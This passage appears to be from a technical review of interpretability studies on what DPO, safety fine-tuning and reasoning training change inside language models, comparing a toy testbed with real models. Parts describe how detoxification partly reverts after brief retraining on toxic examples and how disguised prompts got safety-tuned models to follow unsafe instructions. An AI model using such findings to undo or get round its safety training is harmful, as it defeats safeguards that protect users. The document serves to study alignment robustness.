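| Value vector points | Coefficient before DPO | Push before DPO | How DPO makes it less toxic | Share of these neurons in GPT-2 | Share in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
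| Towards toxicity | Positive | Toxic | Lowers the coefficient | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Anti-toxic | Makes it more negative | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Anti-toxic | Raises it | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Toxic | Raises it towards zero or above | 50.9% | 25.5% |

A neuron in the last row has a value vector that points away from toxicity, but its negative coefficient reverses the direction, so the neuron adds a little toxicity. Raising a coefficient from −0.10 to −0.05 halves that contribution.

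GPT-2's groups are lopsided because 87% of its neurons have a negative average coefficient, compared with about half in the other three models. The explanation of GPT-2's offset therefore can't apply unchanged to the larger models. If all the value vectors in Llama shifted backwards together, those with negative coefficients would push the residual stream forwards, those with positive coefficients would push it back, and much of the effect would cancel.

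Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, but less in Gemma and Llama. The scores therefore only partly support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the patch matches or exceeds the effect of DPO. The patch lowered toxicity to 0.139 in GPT-2, compared with 0.210 for DPO, and to 0.138 in Mistral, compared with 0.191. It fell slightly short in Gemma, at 0.260 compared with 0.245, and further short in Llama, at 0.278 compared with 0.241. The patch had 121% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 117% in Mistral, 94% in Gemma and 85% in Llama.

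The patch overshoots because it includes the neurons that moved in the helpful direction and leaves out those that moved the other way. When Yang and colleagues patched only the neurons that had become more toxic, the scores rose above those of the original models, to 0.853 in GPT-2 and between 0.536 and 0.686 in the others. DPO makes both sets of changes, so patching only the helpful ones doesn't fully reproduce it. The helpful-only patch also made the models somewhat worse at continuing Wikipedia sentences, with less overlap with the real text than before, whereas DPO left this overlap almost unchanged.

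The number four is also not very significant in itself, because the groups cover every combination of two signs, so any neuron that became less toxic must fall into one of them. Together they contain 57,501 neurons in GPT-2 and 239,460 in Llama, more than half of all the MLP neurons in each model. It is not very surprising that patching more than half the neurons, all selected because they became less toxic, reproduces most of the effect. The more useful result is how much of the effect lies outside the first group. In Llama, patching that whole group, some 61,000 neurons, left the score at 0.488, the same as with the 256 most toxic-aligned neurons.

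Yang and colleagues ran a better test of the account, using no information from the trained models. They adjusted the coefficients of 55% of the neurons in the original models by 1%, raising or lowering each one according to its sign and the direction of the neuron's value vector. This brought toxicity to 0.203 in GPT-2 and 0.241 in Llama, nearly the same as DPO, and below DPO's level in the other two models. The edited models also scored lower on the Wikipedia measure. The experiment shows that very small changes to about half the neurons can be enough to reduce toxicity this much, but not that DPO reduces it in the same way.

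The four groups also depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. In GPT-2, Yang and colleagues tried three directions instead, corresponding roughly to strong swearing, milder insults and sexual language. About 75% of value vectors then pointed towards toxicity on at least one of the three and away from it on another, so the vectors no longer sorted cleanly into the four groups. The spread of small changes across the network doesn't depend on the grouping.

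### Spread out in what sense?

Yang and colleagues found no correlation between how toxic a neuron's value vector is and how its activation shifted, and called the shifts "largely random". That description looks too strong given the results of Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), who trained models on the same pairs in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. They plotted the size of each neuron's change, ignoring its direction, and got a U-shape, with the largest changes under DPO in the neurons pointing most strongly towards or away from toxicity. An ordinary correlation can miss a U-shape completely, so both results can be right. DPO changes neurons throughout the model, but the size of each neuron's change is related to toxicity.

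In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that the effects of refusal and harmlessness training were even more concentrated. They applied DPO to Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B after ordinary instruction training, then ranked neurons solely by how much their activations had changed. Copying the activations of the top 20,000 neurons from the DPO model into the pre-DPO model at every token restored most of the safety gain, while copying those of the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. Chen and colleagues report that over 90% of the gain was restored. Calculated as a share of the change DPO made, like the toxicity figures above, their scores on the main safety benchmark give 102% for Llama, 97% for Mistral and 81% for Gemma.

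Those 20,000 neurons make up 2.9% to 5.7% of each model's total, so the change is sparse in relative terms. But Jain and colleagues needed to delete only five to fifteen neurons to bring an old skill back, and these results include nothing comparable. The training method also limits what the study can show about either claim. Chen and colleagues trained only scaling factors for the MLP activations and froze all the original weights, so the weights were certain to be preserved and the change could not appear in the attention heads.

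Evidence on which layers matter is weaker and less consistent. *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) copied activations from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base version, one layer at a time. The effect on the model's preference for the better of two answers was concentrated around layer 8 of 16. The study covers one pair of models and 80 pairs of answers, and the tuned model is Meta's general release, not one trained with DPO alone. Because a layer's activations also carry everything that earlier layers have added, the peak shows where copied activations have the most influence, which need not be where training changed the weights.

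*D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) places the change later, mostly in layers 22 to 30 of Llama-2-7B, and reports that DPO moves activations in nearly the same direction for every prompt. However, it gives few details of its methods, and its mathematical argument has a gap. For a fixed pair of words, the loss favours a single direction, the difference between the two words' output vectors. But the words differ from one training example to the next, and *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) points out that a common direction then follows only under a further approximation.

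A change can be spread across many weights and still shift activations in one direction. Lee and colleagues found this in GPT-2, where thousands of small weight changes across many layers produced one consistent shift in the residual stream. The change is distributed in the weights, though it may well look simple and low-dimensional in the activations. The testbed's claim that the change was localized in neurons and layers, where a few deletions could undo it, does not hold in GPT-2.

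Real language models also do not always show this spread. Sepahvand and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on the toxicity pairs with a different objective, which pushes the model to represent toxic and harmless text indistinguishably. On a sample prompt, the resulting changes were concentrated in the later layers and at the toxic words, while DPO's were smaller and scattered over layers and words. Their objective also keeps the model close to its original version, but only on harmless text, so such a constraint does not by itself rule out a localized change.

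### What returns after retraining

The testbed claim that fine-tuning preserves the mechanism behind a suppressed behaviour is the one that carries over best to toxicity. In all four models that Yang and colleagues trained, the toxic value vectors were nearly unchanged after DPO. The evidence that the behaviour can be revived is weaker, although it could return in GPT-2.

The closest test comes from Sepahvand and colleagues, who briefly retrained their DPO models on ten of the toxic examples. In GPT-2 medium, DPO had lowered toxicity on prompts outside the training set from 0.513 to 0.224, and retraining raised it to 0.357, reversing 46% of the drop. In Gemma-2B, DPO had lowered it from 0.486 to 0.244, and retraining raised it to 0.304, reversing 25%. This is a substantial recovery from so little data, but it is much less complete than in the testbed, where models with enough pretraining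 exposure fully regained the old skill. The difference may be due to the amount of retraining, since Jain and colleagues followed the recovery over thousands of iterations, whereas these figures come from a single point after a short run.

The content of the retraining data mattered in GPT-2 but apparently not in Gemma. A thousand harmless examples raised GPT-2's toxicity only from 0.224 to 0.237, so the toxic examples caused most of its return. In Gemma, harmless examples led to the same 0.304 as toxic ones, which suggests that any further training can undo some of DPO's effect in that model, even if it teaches the model nothing about toxicity.

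Even the models trained to erase toxic representations partly reverted. In GPT-2 medium, toxicity rose from 0.206 to 0.294 after retraining on the ten toxic examples, 29% of the way back to its original level. This could mean the erasure was incomplete, or that ten examples are enough to teach a language model some toxicity from scratch. Telling these explanations apart would require a GPT-2 pretrained on text without insults, which would be expensive but possible.

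## Testing whether an improved skill runs on the old circuit: entity tracking and arithmetic

Training GPT-2 on toxicity pairs removed a behaviour, but people more often fine-tune a model to improve a skill. In that case, the testbed results imply that if pretraining has already taught a strongly relevant skill, fine-tuning should build on it instead of creating a new one. Several groups have tested this on real language models by locating the circuit for a skill before fine-tuning and checking whether the improved model still uses it.

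Their answers differ, partly because a model can reuse a circuit at three levels. It reuses the circuit's nodes if the same components still matter, its edges if the same connections between components still matter, and its function if the components still do the same jobs. After fine-tuning, the heads in the Mary-and-John circuit might all remain important but take their information from different places, which would change the edges but not the nodes. Or the name-copying heads might keep their connections but start copying the repeated name, which would change only the function.

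### Tracking objects in boxes

Prakash and colleagues studied entity tracking, the ability to remember which object goes with which place or person. Their prompts list seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and so on) and end with "Box F contains the". The right answer is "apple", and a random guess among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. The list names each object before its box but the question names the box first, so the model can't answer by finding an earlier copy of the question's wording and continuing it.

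Prakash and colleagues compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on user-shared conversations. Goat-7B was fine-tuned on synthetic arithmetic problems with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They made the third, FLoat-7B, by training all of Llama's weights on Goat's data. Llama and Vicuna solved about two thirds of the box problems, and the two arithmetic models solved 82%. Entity tracking therefore improved as a by-product of arithmetic training, whereas the fine-tuning data in the counting testbed directly targeted a closely related skill.

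To find Llama's circuit, they used path patching, a form of activation patching that alters one connection at a time. They replaced the signal on a path between two components with the signal from a prompt with random boxes, objects and question. If p is the original probability of the right object and p′ the probability after the replacement, the path's score is

(p′ − p) / p

A score of −0.5 means that the replacement halved the probability. They started with the heads that affect the output directly, then looked for the heads that feed those, and worked backwards. They kept 90 heads and pruned the ones that contributed least, which left 72. (Four heads act at more than one word and count more than once, so there are 67 different heads.)

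| Group | Heads | Where they act | Apparent job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | The box label in the list | Gather information about the surrounding phrase |
| Position detectors | 20 | The box label in the question | Work out where in the list the right object is |
| Position transmitters | 7 | The last word of the prompt | Bring that position to the last word |
| Value fetchers | 40 | The last word of the prompt | Look up the object at that position and output it |

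Patching between pairs of prompts identifies what each group of heads does. Suppose one prompt lists a document, a pot and a cross in separate boxes and queries the first box, while another lists a book, a cup and a computer and queries the third. If a head carries the object itself, patching it from the second prompt into the first should produce "computer". If it carries the object's position in the list, the result should be "cross". All 40 value fetchers carried the object, while 14 of the 20 detectors and five of the seven transmitters carried the position. Llama appears to find an object by tracking its position in the list.

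This account is incomplete. Prakash and colleagues couldn't establish what the structure readers do and named them after what they attend to. When they patched the position transmitters from prompts with small changes, such as extra text or a missing comma, the model produced the object they predicted at most 38% of the time.

The same heads had the same roles in all three fine-tuned models. The value fetchers had become better at retrieving the right object, and Prakash and colleagues found no new kind of step. This is direct evidence that the fine-tuned models reuse the old circuit's functions, which comparing lists of components can't provide.

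### How much of the gain comes from the old circuit?

Prakash and colleagues then ran Llama's circuit inside each of the other models, ablating every attention head outside the circuit. They also searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat separately and tested the ones they found in every model. The table shows accuracy on 500 box problems.

| Model | Full model | Llama's circuit (72 heads) | Goat's circuit (175 heads) | FLoat's circuit (175 heads) |
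|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Random circuits of the same size scored almost zero, so these heads clearly matter. Llama's circuit has a faithfulness of 0.89 in Goat and 0.88 in FLoat, but most of that score comes from what the circuit could already do before fine-tuning. If the circuit had not improved at all, its faithfulness would still have been 0.66 / 0.82 = 0.80.

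The gain in accuracy is a better measure. Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised accuracy by 0.16. The old circuit's accuracy rose by 0.07 in Goat and 0.06 in FLoat, about 40% of the gain, and the rest depends on heads outside the circuit. The 40% is rough because each accuracy, measured on 500 problems, has a standard error of about 0.02. It may also overstate the old heads' contribution, because the test left every MLP layer running, so any improvement in those layers is counted as part of the circuit's gain.

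Prakash and colleagues conclude from the larger circuits in Goat and FLoat that fine-tuning added components. The sizes are weak evidence for this. Path patching has no natural cut-off, and they started with 200 heads for each arithmetic model but only 90 for Llama, so pruning would have had to remove more than half of the 200 for the sizes to match. They also describe the larger circuits as approximately containing the old one. Each shares 54 of its 72 heads, counting only those that stayed in the same group, so a quarter are missing. (Five of the 18 missing from Goat's circuit turn up there in a different group.)

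The most surprising result in the table is that untuned Llama scores 0.77 with Goat's circuit. Switching off the heads outside that circuit raised Llama's accuracy by 0.11, about two thirds of what fine-tuning achieved. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of those heads interfere with the right answer. If so, Llama was already better at tracking objects than its answers showed, and fine-tuning may have worked partly by reducing interference. This would fit the testbed's picture well, in which fine-tuning adds a change on top of an intact skill. However, FLoat's circuit has the same number of heads and comes from a model trained on the same data, and it lifts Llama only to 0.69. I wouldn't rely much on the interference explanation until someone finds the heads responsible.

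### Pasting activations from one model into another

To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues invented cross-model activation patching. They gave the same prompt to Llama and a fine-tuned model, then replaced the output of selected heads in Llama with the output of the same heads in the fine-tuned model. Replacing the output of the value fetchers brought Llama up to the level of Goat and FLoat. Replacing the output of the position transmitters also helped substantially.

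The value fetchers output the answer, so pasting them in from a better model improves the answers wherever the improvement began. The gain from pasting in the position transmitters is more informative because it shows that part of the improvement arises earlier, before the model has located the answer. These experiments used heads from the larger circuits of Goat and FLoat, so they don't show that the original 72 heads can produce the whole gain.

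Still, Llama could use the imported activations without any adjustment, which is good evidence that the models share a way of encoding positions and objects as well as a general strategy. If fine-tuning had changed that encoding, the patches would have failed.

It is less certain how far the finding extends. Goat and FLoat share a base model and a training set, so they are closer to one example of arithmetic training helping entity tracking than to two. Vicuna's accuracy rose by only 0.01. The task is also a simple form of tracking, because the boxes' contents never change during a problem. Prakash and colleagues leave open how their circuit relates to the "binding IDs" that Feng and Steinhardt reported in 2023, which are vectors that mark an entity and its attribute as belonging together.

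### Arithmetic that the base model does badly

Reuse is less surprising if the model already has the skill. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-2 gets about 98% on the Mary-and-John task, and Llama solves most of the box problems. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025; not the Wang who led the Mary-and-John study) argue that earlier studies found reuse because their models could already do the tasks. They chose tasks on which the base model does badly: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples and simple linear functions. Accuracy before fine-tuning was lowest, at 10%, on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 500, and highest, at 47%, on the same task with numbers up to 100. Full fine-tuning raised these scores to 64% and 97%.

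Most of the experiments used Pythia-1.4B, with GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B for comparison. To find circuits, Wang and colleagues used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates the effect of patching each edge without having to patch them one by one:

score = |(e_corr − e_clean)ᵀ · (1/m) Σₖ ∇L(eₖ)|

e_clean is the activation along an edge on a normal prompt, and e_corr is the activation on a corrupted prompt, such as one with a plus sign changed to a minus. ∇L is the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of a small change in the activation on the loss. The method averages this gradient over m = 5 points between the two activations. An edge scores highly if its activation differs between the prompts and that difference affects the output. Wang and colleagues kept the top 5% of edges.

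They then saved the model repeatedly during fine-tuning and counted how many nodes and edges entered or left the circuit from one checkpoint to the next:

Δ_S = (1/n) Σₜ (changes from checkpoint t to t + 1) / S₀ × 100%

S₀ is the number of nodes or edges in the initial circuit, and n is the number of steps between checkpoints. The rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. New nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, and the earliest layers changed little. Edges also changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning and two other lightweight methods, and in the two larger models. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits by rewiring existing components, which contrasts with what Prakash and colleagues found.

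The ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because edges almost inevitably change more than nodes. A component normally stays in such a circuit as long as one of its edges does. If a head has 20 edges in the circuit and ten are replaced, half of its edges have changed but the head still counts as unchanged. The rate also adds up changes between neighbouring checkpoints, so an edge that leaves and comes back counts twice. A useful baseline would be the ratio for a model fine-tuned on something unrelated to arithmetic.

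It is also unclear what the "old circuit" did. Wang and colleagues report faithfulness above 70% on every task even before fine-tuning, but a faithful circuit in a model that gets 10% of its sums right mostly reproduces wrong answers. The circuit may just produce plausible numbers, in which case replacing it would not amount to replacing a mechanism for addition.

Their best evidence that the edge changes matter comes from using them to guide training. They found the five layers whose edges had changed most, started again from the original model and gave those layers more trainable parameters. On addition and subtraction up to 300, accuracy reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose five layers at random. On number sequences, accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 81.7% for random layers. So the edge changes point to layers where the model learns the task, but this doesn't show whether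 the model discards an older method there.

### Does a weak starting skill explain the difference?

Wang and colleagues' argument fits the testbed well. Jain and colleagues' low-exposure model also started out weak at counting b, and when there was no planted shortcut, fine-tuning at the medium rate taught it the skill without producing a wrapper. The testbed therefore roughly predicts that fine-tuning will substantially rebuild a weak skill, so the arithmetic results are not a counterexample to the wrapper claim.

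But accuracy is not a very good proxy for pretraining exposure, because in the testbed it also depended on how long pretraining lasted. Nobody controlled how often Pythia saw subtraction in pretraining.

The two real-model studies also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the starting skill. Wang and colleagues used different models, trained directly on the task they measured, and compared individual edges, whereas Prakash and colleagues compared attention heads and their functions. The two studies largely agree on nodes, since Wang and colleagues also report that nodes were highly similar before and after fine-tuning. Running the same edge analysis on a skill that Pythia already had would have been a fairer comparison.

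Wang and colleagues' data allow a partial test of whether a weak starting skill causes the rewiring. Across the five ranges for addition and subtraction, starting accuracy falls from 47% to 10% while the type of problem stays the same. If a weak starting skill is the cause, edges should change more in the higher ranges. Wang and colleagues calculated the change rates for every range but do not discuss whether the rates follow this pattern.

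### Converting a model to fill in blanks

Another comparison comes from a more drastic kind of retraining, which turns an autoregressive model into a masked diffusion model. An autoregressive model, the ordinary kind of language model, predicts each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Some developers retrain an autoregressive model because training a masked diffusion model from scratch is expensive.

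*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B with their converted versions, Dream-7B and DiffuLLaMA-7B. Two of the four tasks, the Mary-and-John task and Greater-Than, depend mainly on earlier text. In Greater-Than, the model gives a year later than one already mentioned. The other two tasks depend on the sequence as a whole. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and in semantic infilling it supplies a missing phrase in the middle of a text.

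For each task, they used 500 examples that both models in a pair solved, and kept the 1,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores in each model. They also calculated the average layer of the computation, Σ l·A_l / Σ A_l, where A_l is the total score of the components in layer l. The table gives the number of edges the two sets share, calculated from the published overlap scores.

| Task | Original model | Accuracy before and after | Shared edges | Average layer before and after |
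|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John | Qwen | 96%, 90% | 324 | 17.5, 20.4 |
| Mary-and-John | Llama-2 | 97%, 88% | 162 | 18.2, 19.8 |
| Greater-Than | Qwen | 96%, 92% | 450 | 18.7, 14.4 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-2 | 94%, 83% | 102 | 17.3, 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen | 24%, 48% | 16 | 16.5, 4.8 |
| Countdown | Llama-2 | 25%, 32% | 62 | 17.1, 5.3 |
| Semantic infilling | Qwen | 63%, 75% | 367 | 13.7, 3.8 |
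| Semantic infilling | Llama-2 | 64%, 70% | 35 | 13.1, 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves more of the old computation on Mary-and-John and Greater-Than and reorganizes it on the other tasks. The average layer supports this quite well, moving about ten layers earlier on Countdown and infilling, four to six layers earlier on Greater-Than, and slightly later on Mary-and-John. The shared edges support it less well. In the Qwen pair, infilling kept more edges than Mary-and-John, and even the best-preserved task lost more than half. Corrupting the Mary-and-John prompts differently also changes the number of edges the Qwen pair shares, from 324 to about 560.

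The shared edges are important, however. Deleting them cut accuracy on Mary-and-John to 28%, while deleting the same number of random edges from outside the shared set left it at 92%. On Countdown, deleting selected early-layer components of a converted model cut accuracy from 91% to 35%, while control deletions left it at 89%.

Kong and colleagues attribute the split to whether a task requires the whole sequence, but the models' original accuracy may also explain it. The models already scored 94% or more on the two tasks that kept more of their old computation, and much lower on the two whose computation moved. Only those last two improved. Wang and colleagues' argument about weak skills therefore predicts the same split, and four tasks are too few to tell which explanation is right. Testing a task that requires the whole sequence but that the original model already does well would help.

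The components function differently after conversion even on the Mary-and-John task. Kong and colleagues measured how selectively the main components promote names. Median selectivity fell from 0.90 in Qwen to 0.31 in Dream, and from 0.89 in Llama-2 to 0.05 in DiffuLLaMA. The converted models seem to spread the work over many components instead of relying on a few heads that strongly favour names.

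### Locating components before training

Some efficient fine-tuning methods locate the components that matter for a task in the original model and train only those, on the assumption that the circuit will stay in the same place. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Interpretability* that this is misleading for novel tasks, because the original model doesn't yet have the mechanism the method is meant to find.

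They tested this on Mistral-7B by training only 20% of the weights, chosen in different ways. The table shows the resulting accuracy on true-or-false logic problems and on arithmetic, two tasks where the original model's accuracy was near zero.

| Weights trained | Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 69.3% | 15.7% |
| A random selection | 88.3% | 43.8% |
| Those located in the original model | 87.5% | 55.8% |
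| Those located after a brief trial of training | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| Those forecast to matter after training | 98.5% | 98.8% |

Locating weights in the original model was clearly worse than forecasting. Whether it "misleads" depends on how it compares with random selection. It was slightly worse than random on logic but 12 points better on arithmetic, even though arithmetic was supposedly novel. It is fairer to say that the original model contains some information about where it will learn arithmetic and little about where it will learn the logic task.

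The first row is also odd because 15.7% is about what guessing would give on arithmetic problems with seven answer options. Training all the weights had evidently failed. Some of the differences between the rows could reflect which selections happened to train well at the chosen settings.

The forecast itself is relevant to how far skills move. Chen and colleagues first train on 1% of the data at 1% of the normal learning rate, which changes the weights θ by a small amount Δθ. They then assume that full training would continue in the same direction, K times as far, and estimate each component's eventual effect E on the task as

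E(θ_final) ≈ E(θ) + ½[S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

S is the rate at which the component's effect changes as the weights change. Chen and colleagues tried different values of K and compared each forecast with a fully trained model. Values from 10 to 80 worked well for tasks with a starting accuracy near zero, while the best values for tasks the model could already do were between 0 and 10. This suggests that familiar skills need a smaller change, as Wang and colleagues' argument implies. However, K is only a rough measure of distance because the size of one step Δθ differs between tasks.

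The results for familiar tasks are harder to reconcile with reuse. Chen and colleagues listed the 50 most important components for each of four standard tasks, including Mary-and-John, before and after full fine-tuning. Only nine to 13 of the 50 components (18% to 26%) were on both lists. The forecasts were more accurate, at 28% to 36%, but still missed most of the components on the later list. If these lists are right, the most important components change a lot even when the model already has the skill before fine-tuning.

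Prakash and colleagues found 75% of the old heads again, but they trained on a different task, looked for more heads and counted whole heads instead of the weight matrices within them. Circuit-finding methods also give considerably different results for a single, unchanged model, so a low overlap doesn't by itself mean that training changed the mechanism.

### What reasoning training adds

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, often breaking off with words such as "wait". In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) examined what training had changed in two of them: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and QwQ-32B, which comes from Qwen2.5-32B. They directly modelled the difference between each reasoning model and the model it came from, rather than finding a circuit in each and comparing the circuits.

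In each layer, they put back the base model's MLP and added a small network, the adapter, beside it:

new MLP output = MLP_base(x) + W_dec · ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc) + b_dec

They trained only the adapter, to make the combined model behave like the reasoning model. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so each unit of the adapter, called a feature, is either active or silent. A penalty keeps most features silent. The combined model's attention layers came from the reasoning model, but without the adapter it showed little sign of reasoning, so the changes to attention alone are not enough.

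The detailed analysis covers the 7B model, which learned from another model's written reasoning. Its adapter has 229,000 features, and an average of 1.4 were active per token. Hu and colleagues traced the hesitation to 5,623 of them, about 2.5%. Most of these promote words such as "wait" and "hmm", and the others respond to formatting at the start of the conversation. Removing them reduced "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 uses per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved answer length. Accuracy was unchanged on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a set of competition math problems. Adding only these features to the hybrid brought "wait" back to 5.5 and restored about three quarters of the length.

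In one example, the model correctly computed the answer, 70, and then wrote "Wait". Hu and colleagues found no meaningful contribution to the "Wait" from the 70 itself, and no adapter features that checked the result. The hesitation features drew mostly on information that the base model already computes. This is the closest these studies come to finding a wrapper in a large real model, meaning a small addition that changes the behaviour, depends on older mechanisms and can be removed with little loss.

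Unlike the change in hesitation, the improvement in *skill* was spread across different kinds of features. Hu and colleagues sorted the adapter's features into three classes. Only 9% related to reasoning itself, while about 37% responded to technical content and 48% to ordinary language. Removing any one class lowered average accuracy by 1.7 to 2.9 points, so no single class accounted for most of the gain. Whether a study finds that the change was localized therefore probably depends on whether it measures hesitation or accuracy.

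The method favours small explanations because it penalises the adapter for using more features. This can't account for the whole result, since altering 50,000 random features had less effect than altering the 5,623. But the adapter covers only the MLPs, and it can't distinguish a new computation from an old one whose output has been rescaled or rotated by training, so it can't show whether training built a new mechanism or enhanced an existing one.

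### Which kind of reuse has anyone shown?

| Study | Nodes | Edges | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | 54 of 72 heads kept | Groups connected in the same way, single edges not compared | Same jobs before and after |
| Wang and colleagues | Mostly kept | Changed two to three times as much as nodes | Not tested |
| Kong and colleagues | Overlap of main components from 0.08 to 0.52 | 16 to 450 of 1,000 kept | Components less specialized |
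| Chen and colleagues | 18% to 26% of the top 50 kept | Not compared before and after training | Not tested |
| Hu and colleagues | Not compared | Not compared | Hesitation relies on older computation |

The testbed's preservation claim is about function. A model could still compute the old answer with many new edges, or fail to compute it with all the old heads in place. The box experiment supports the preservation claim for a skill that pretraining had already taught reasonably well. The large edge changes in arithmetic don't contradict the claim, because nobody has checked what the rewired components do.

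The function column has almost no entries for weak skills. Wang and colleagues could fill part of it with the patching method Prakash and colleagues used. For example, they could patch activations between sums with and without a carried digit, in Pythia before and after fine-tuning. If the same heads handled the carry both before and after, fine-tuning would have strengthened a method the model already had, even if many edges around it had changed.

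## Studies that run one analysis on a toy model and a real one

The counting testbed and the box experiment in Llama differ in research team, task and method as well as in the kind of model, so a disagreement between their results could come from any of these differences. In a paired study, one team applies the same measure to a toy model and a real one, so a difference in method can't explain a mismatch. The toy result also gives a definite prediction to test in the real model.

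Running the same analysis on a toy model and a real one can still give a misleading comparison. Researchers usually finish the toy experiments first, then choose the real model, task and layer knowing which result they hope to see. They may also leave the toy experiments' controls out of the real-model experiments, since controls can be the hardest part to repeat. And the same formula can mean different things in the two models, because a score that is unusual in one layer may be ordinary in a layer of a different shape.

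### Safety fine-tuning on invented instructions

The pair closest to the wrapper claim comes from *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, which treats an instruction as an operator (the task) applied to an operand (what the task is performed on). "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are not, so a model needs both parts to judge whether an instruction is safe.

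In the toy version, each operand is a string of 15 to 25 symbols generated by a PCFG. Each operator is a fixed rule for replacing every symbol with another, and a prompt applies two operators in turn. The researchers divided the strings into two types and decided which operators were unsafe with each. Six of the ten operators used in safety training were safe with one type and unsafe with the other. The researchers first trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters to follow all the instructions, then used safety fine-tuning to teach it to answer the unsafe ones with a "null" symbol, the toy's equivalent of a refusal.

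The team compared three training methods. Let y₊ be the preferred answer, y₋ the other one, and ℓ the usual prediction loss:

Supervised safety fine-tuning: minimize ℓ(y₊)

Unlearning: minimize ℓ(y₊) − γℓ(y₋)

The constant γ sets how strongly unlearning pushes the model away from the wrong answer. The third method was DPO. With every method, the model refused at least 99.6% of unsafe prompts and still followed at least 98.6% of safe ones.

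### What safety training changed in the toy

Safe and unsafe prompts came to produce clearly different activations. For each layer, the team calculated the average activation for safe prompts, μ_S, and for unsafe prompts, μ_U, and scored each prompt by which average its activation a was closer to:

τ = ‖a − μ_U‖ − ‖a − μ_S‖

A positive score means the prompt is closer to the safe average. The two groups moved further apart in the deeper layers, and DPO and unlearning separated them more than supervised training did. The averages come from the labelled groups themselves, so almost any two sets of prompts will differ somewhat on this score. The evidence is therefore that the gap grew during safety training.

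The team then examined the weight change, ΔW = W_after − W_before, in the first matrix of the MLP. A matrix's output space is the set of all outputs it can produce. The main output directions of ΔW were nearly perpendicular to the output space of the old weights, so the change added outputs that the old matrix could not have produced. The change affected unsafe prompts but had almost no effect on safe ones.

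This resembles a wrapper, since it adds to the model's behaviour without changing what the model ordinarily does. It doesn't by itself show that the model can still carry out unsafe instructions. The attack experiments are better evidence of that, because disguised prompts got the fine-tuned models to follow many such instructions without retraining.

### How closely Llama matched

For the real models, the team wrote about 50 prompts by hand and used GPT-4 to expand them into 500 safe and 500 unsafe ones, keeping 100 for evaluation. They compared Meta's base models, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, with their chat versions.

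| Finding in the toy | Check on Llama | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe prompts form separate clusters | Same measure, Llama-2 and Llama-3 | Clusters in the chat models, but not in base Llama-2 |
| The weight change is nearly perpendicular to the old output space | Same measure, Llama-2 | Large angles for most directions |
| The weight change acts mainly on unsafe prompts | Related measure, Llama-2: how far activations leave the space they used to occupy | Unsafe prompts moved further, especially in later layers |
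| Output becomes less sensitive to small changes in unsafe prompts | None given with the other Llama-2 results | |

The toy and Llama results agree well, but only in that their plots look similar, and the weight result needs a baseline. The toy's MLP matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so its output space covers at most a quarter of the available dimensions. The team measured angles by their sine, where 1 means perpendicular, and a random direction would score about √0.75 = 0.87. In Llama-2 7B, where the MLP goes from 4,096 numbers to 11,008, a random direction would score about 0.79. The toy experiment includes a control model that had more ordinary instruction training and no refusals, and its weight change was much less perpendicular, but the Llama comparison has no such control.

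The Llama comparison also has a more serious confound. In the toy model, the "before" model already followed instructions, so the comparison isolates safety training. For Llama, the "before" model is the base model, and the chat model has had both instruction tuning and safety tuning. Meta did not release the version in between, and the team acknowledges that this hinders the weight analysis. Much of ΔW in Llama could therefore come from instruction tuning. The team could have avoided the problem by instruction-tuning a base Llama and then adding safety training separately.

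*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) gives some reason to think that post-training (all the training that follows pretraining) changes refusal in a way it does not change other things. In several model families, the direction representing truthfulness was highly similar before and after post-training, while the direction representing refusal was different. But Du also compared base models with fully post-trained ones, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two stages either.

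Four of the five unsafe prompts the team published use the verbs "hijack", "steal", "injure" and "poison", so a model could put them in a separate cluster based on the verb alone. In the toy, most operators were harmless or harmful depending on the string. Pairs that share a verb, such as "design a cycle" and "design a bomb", would have matched the toy more closely.

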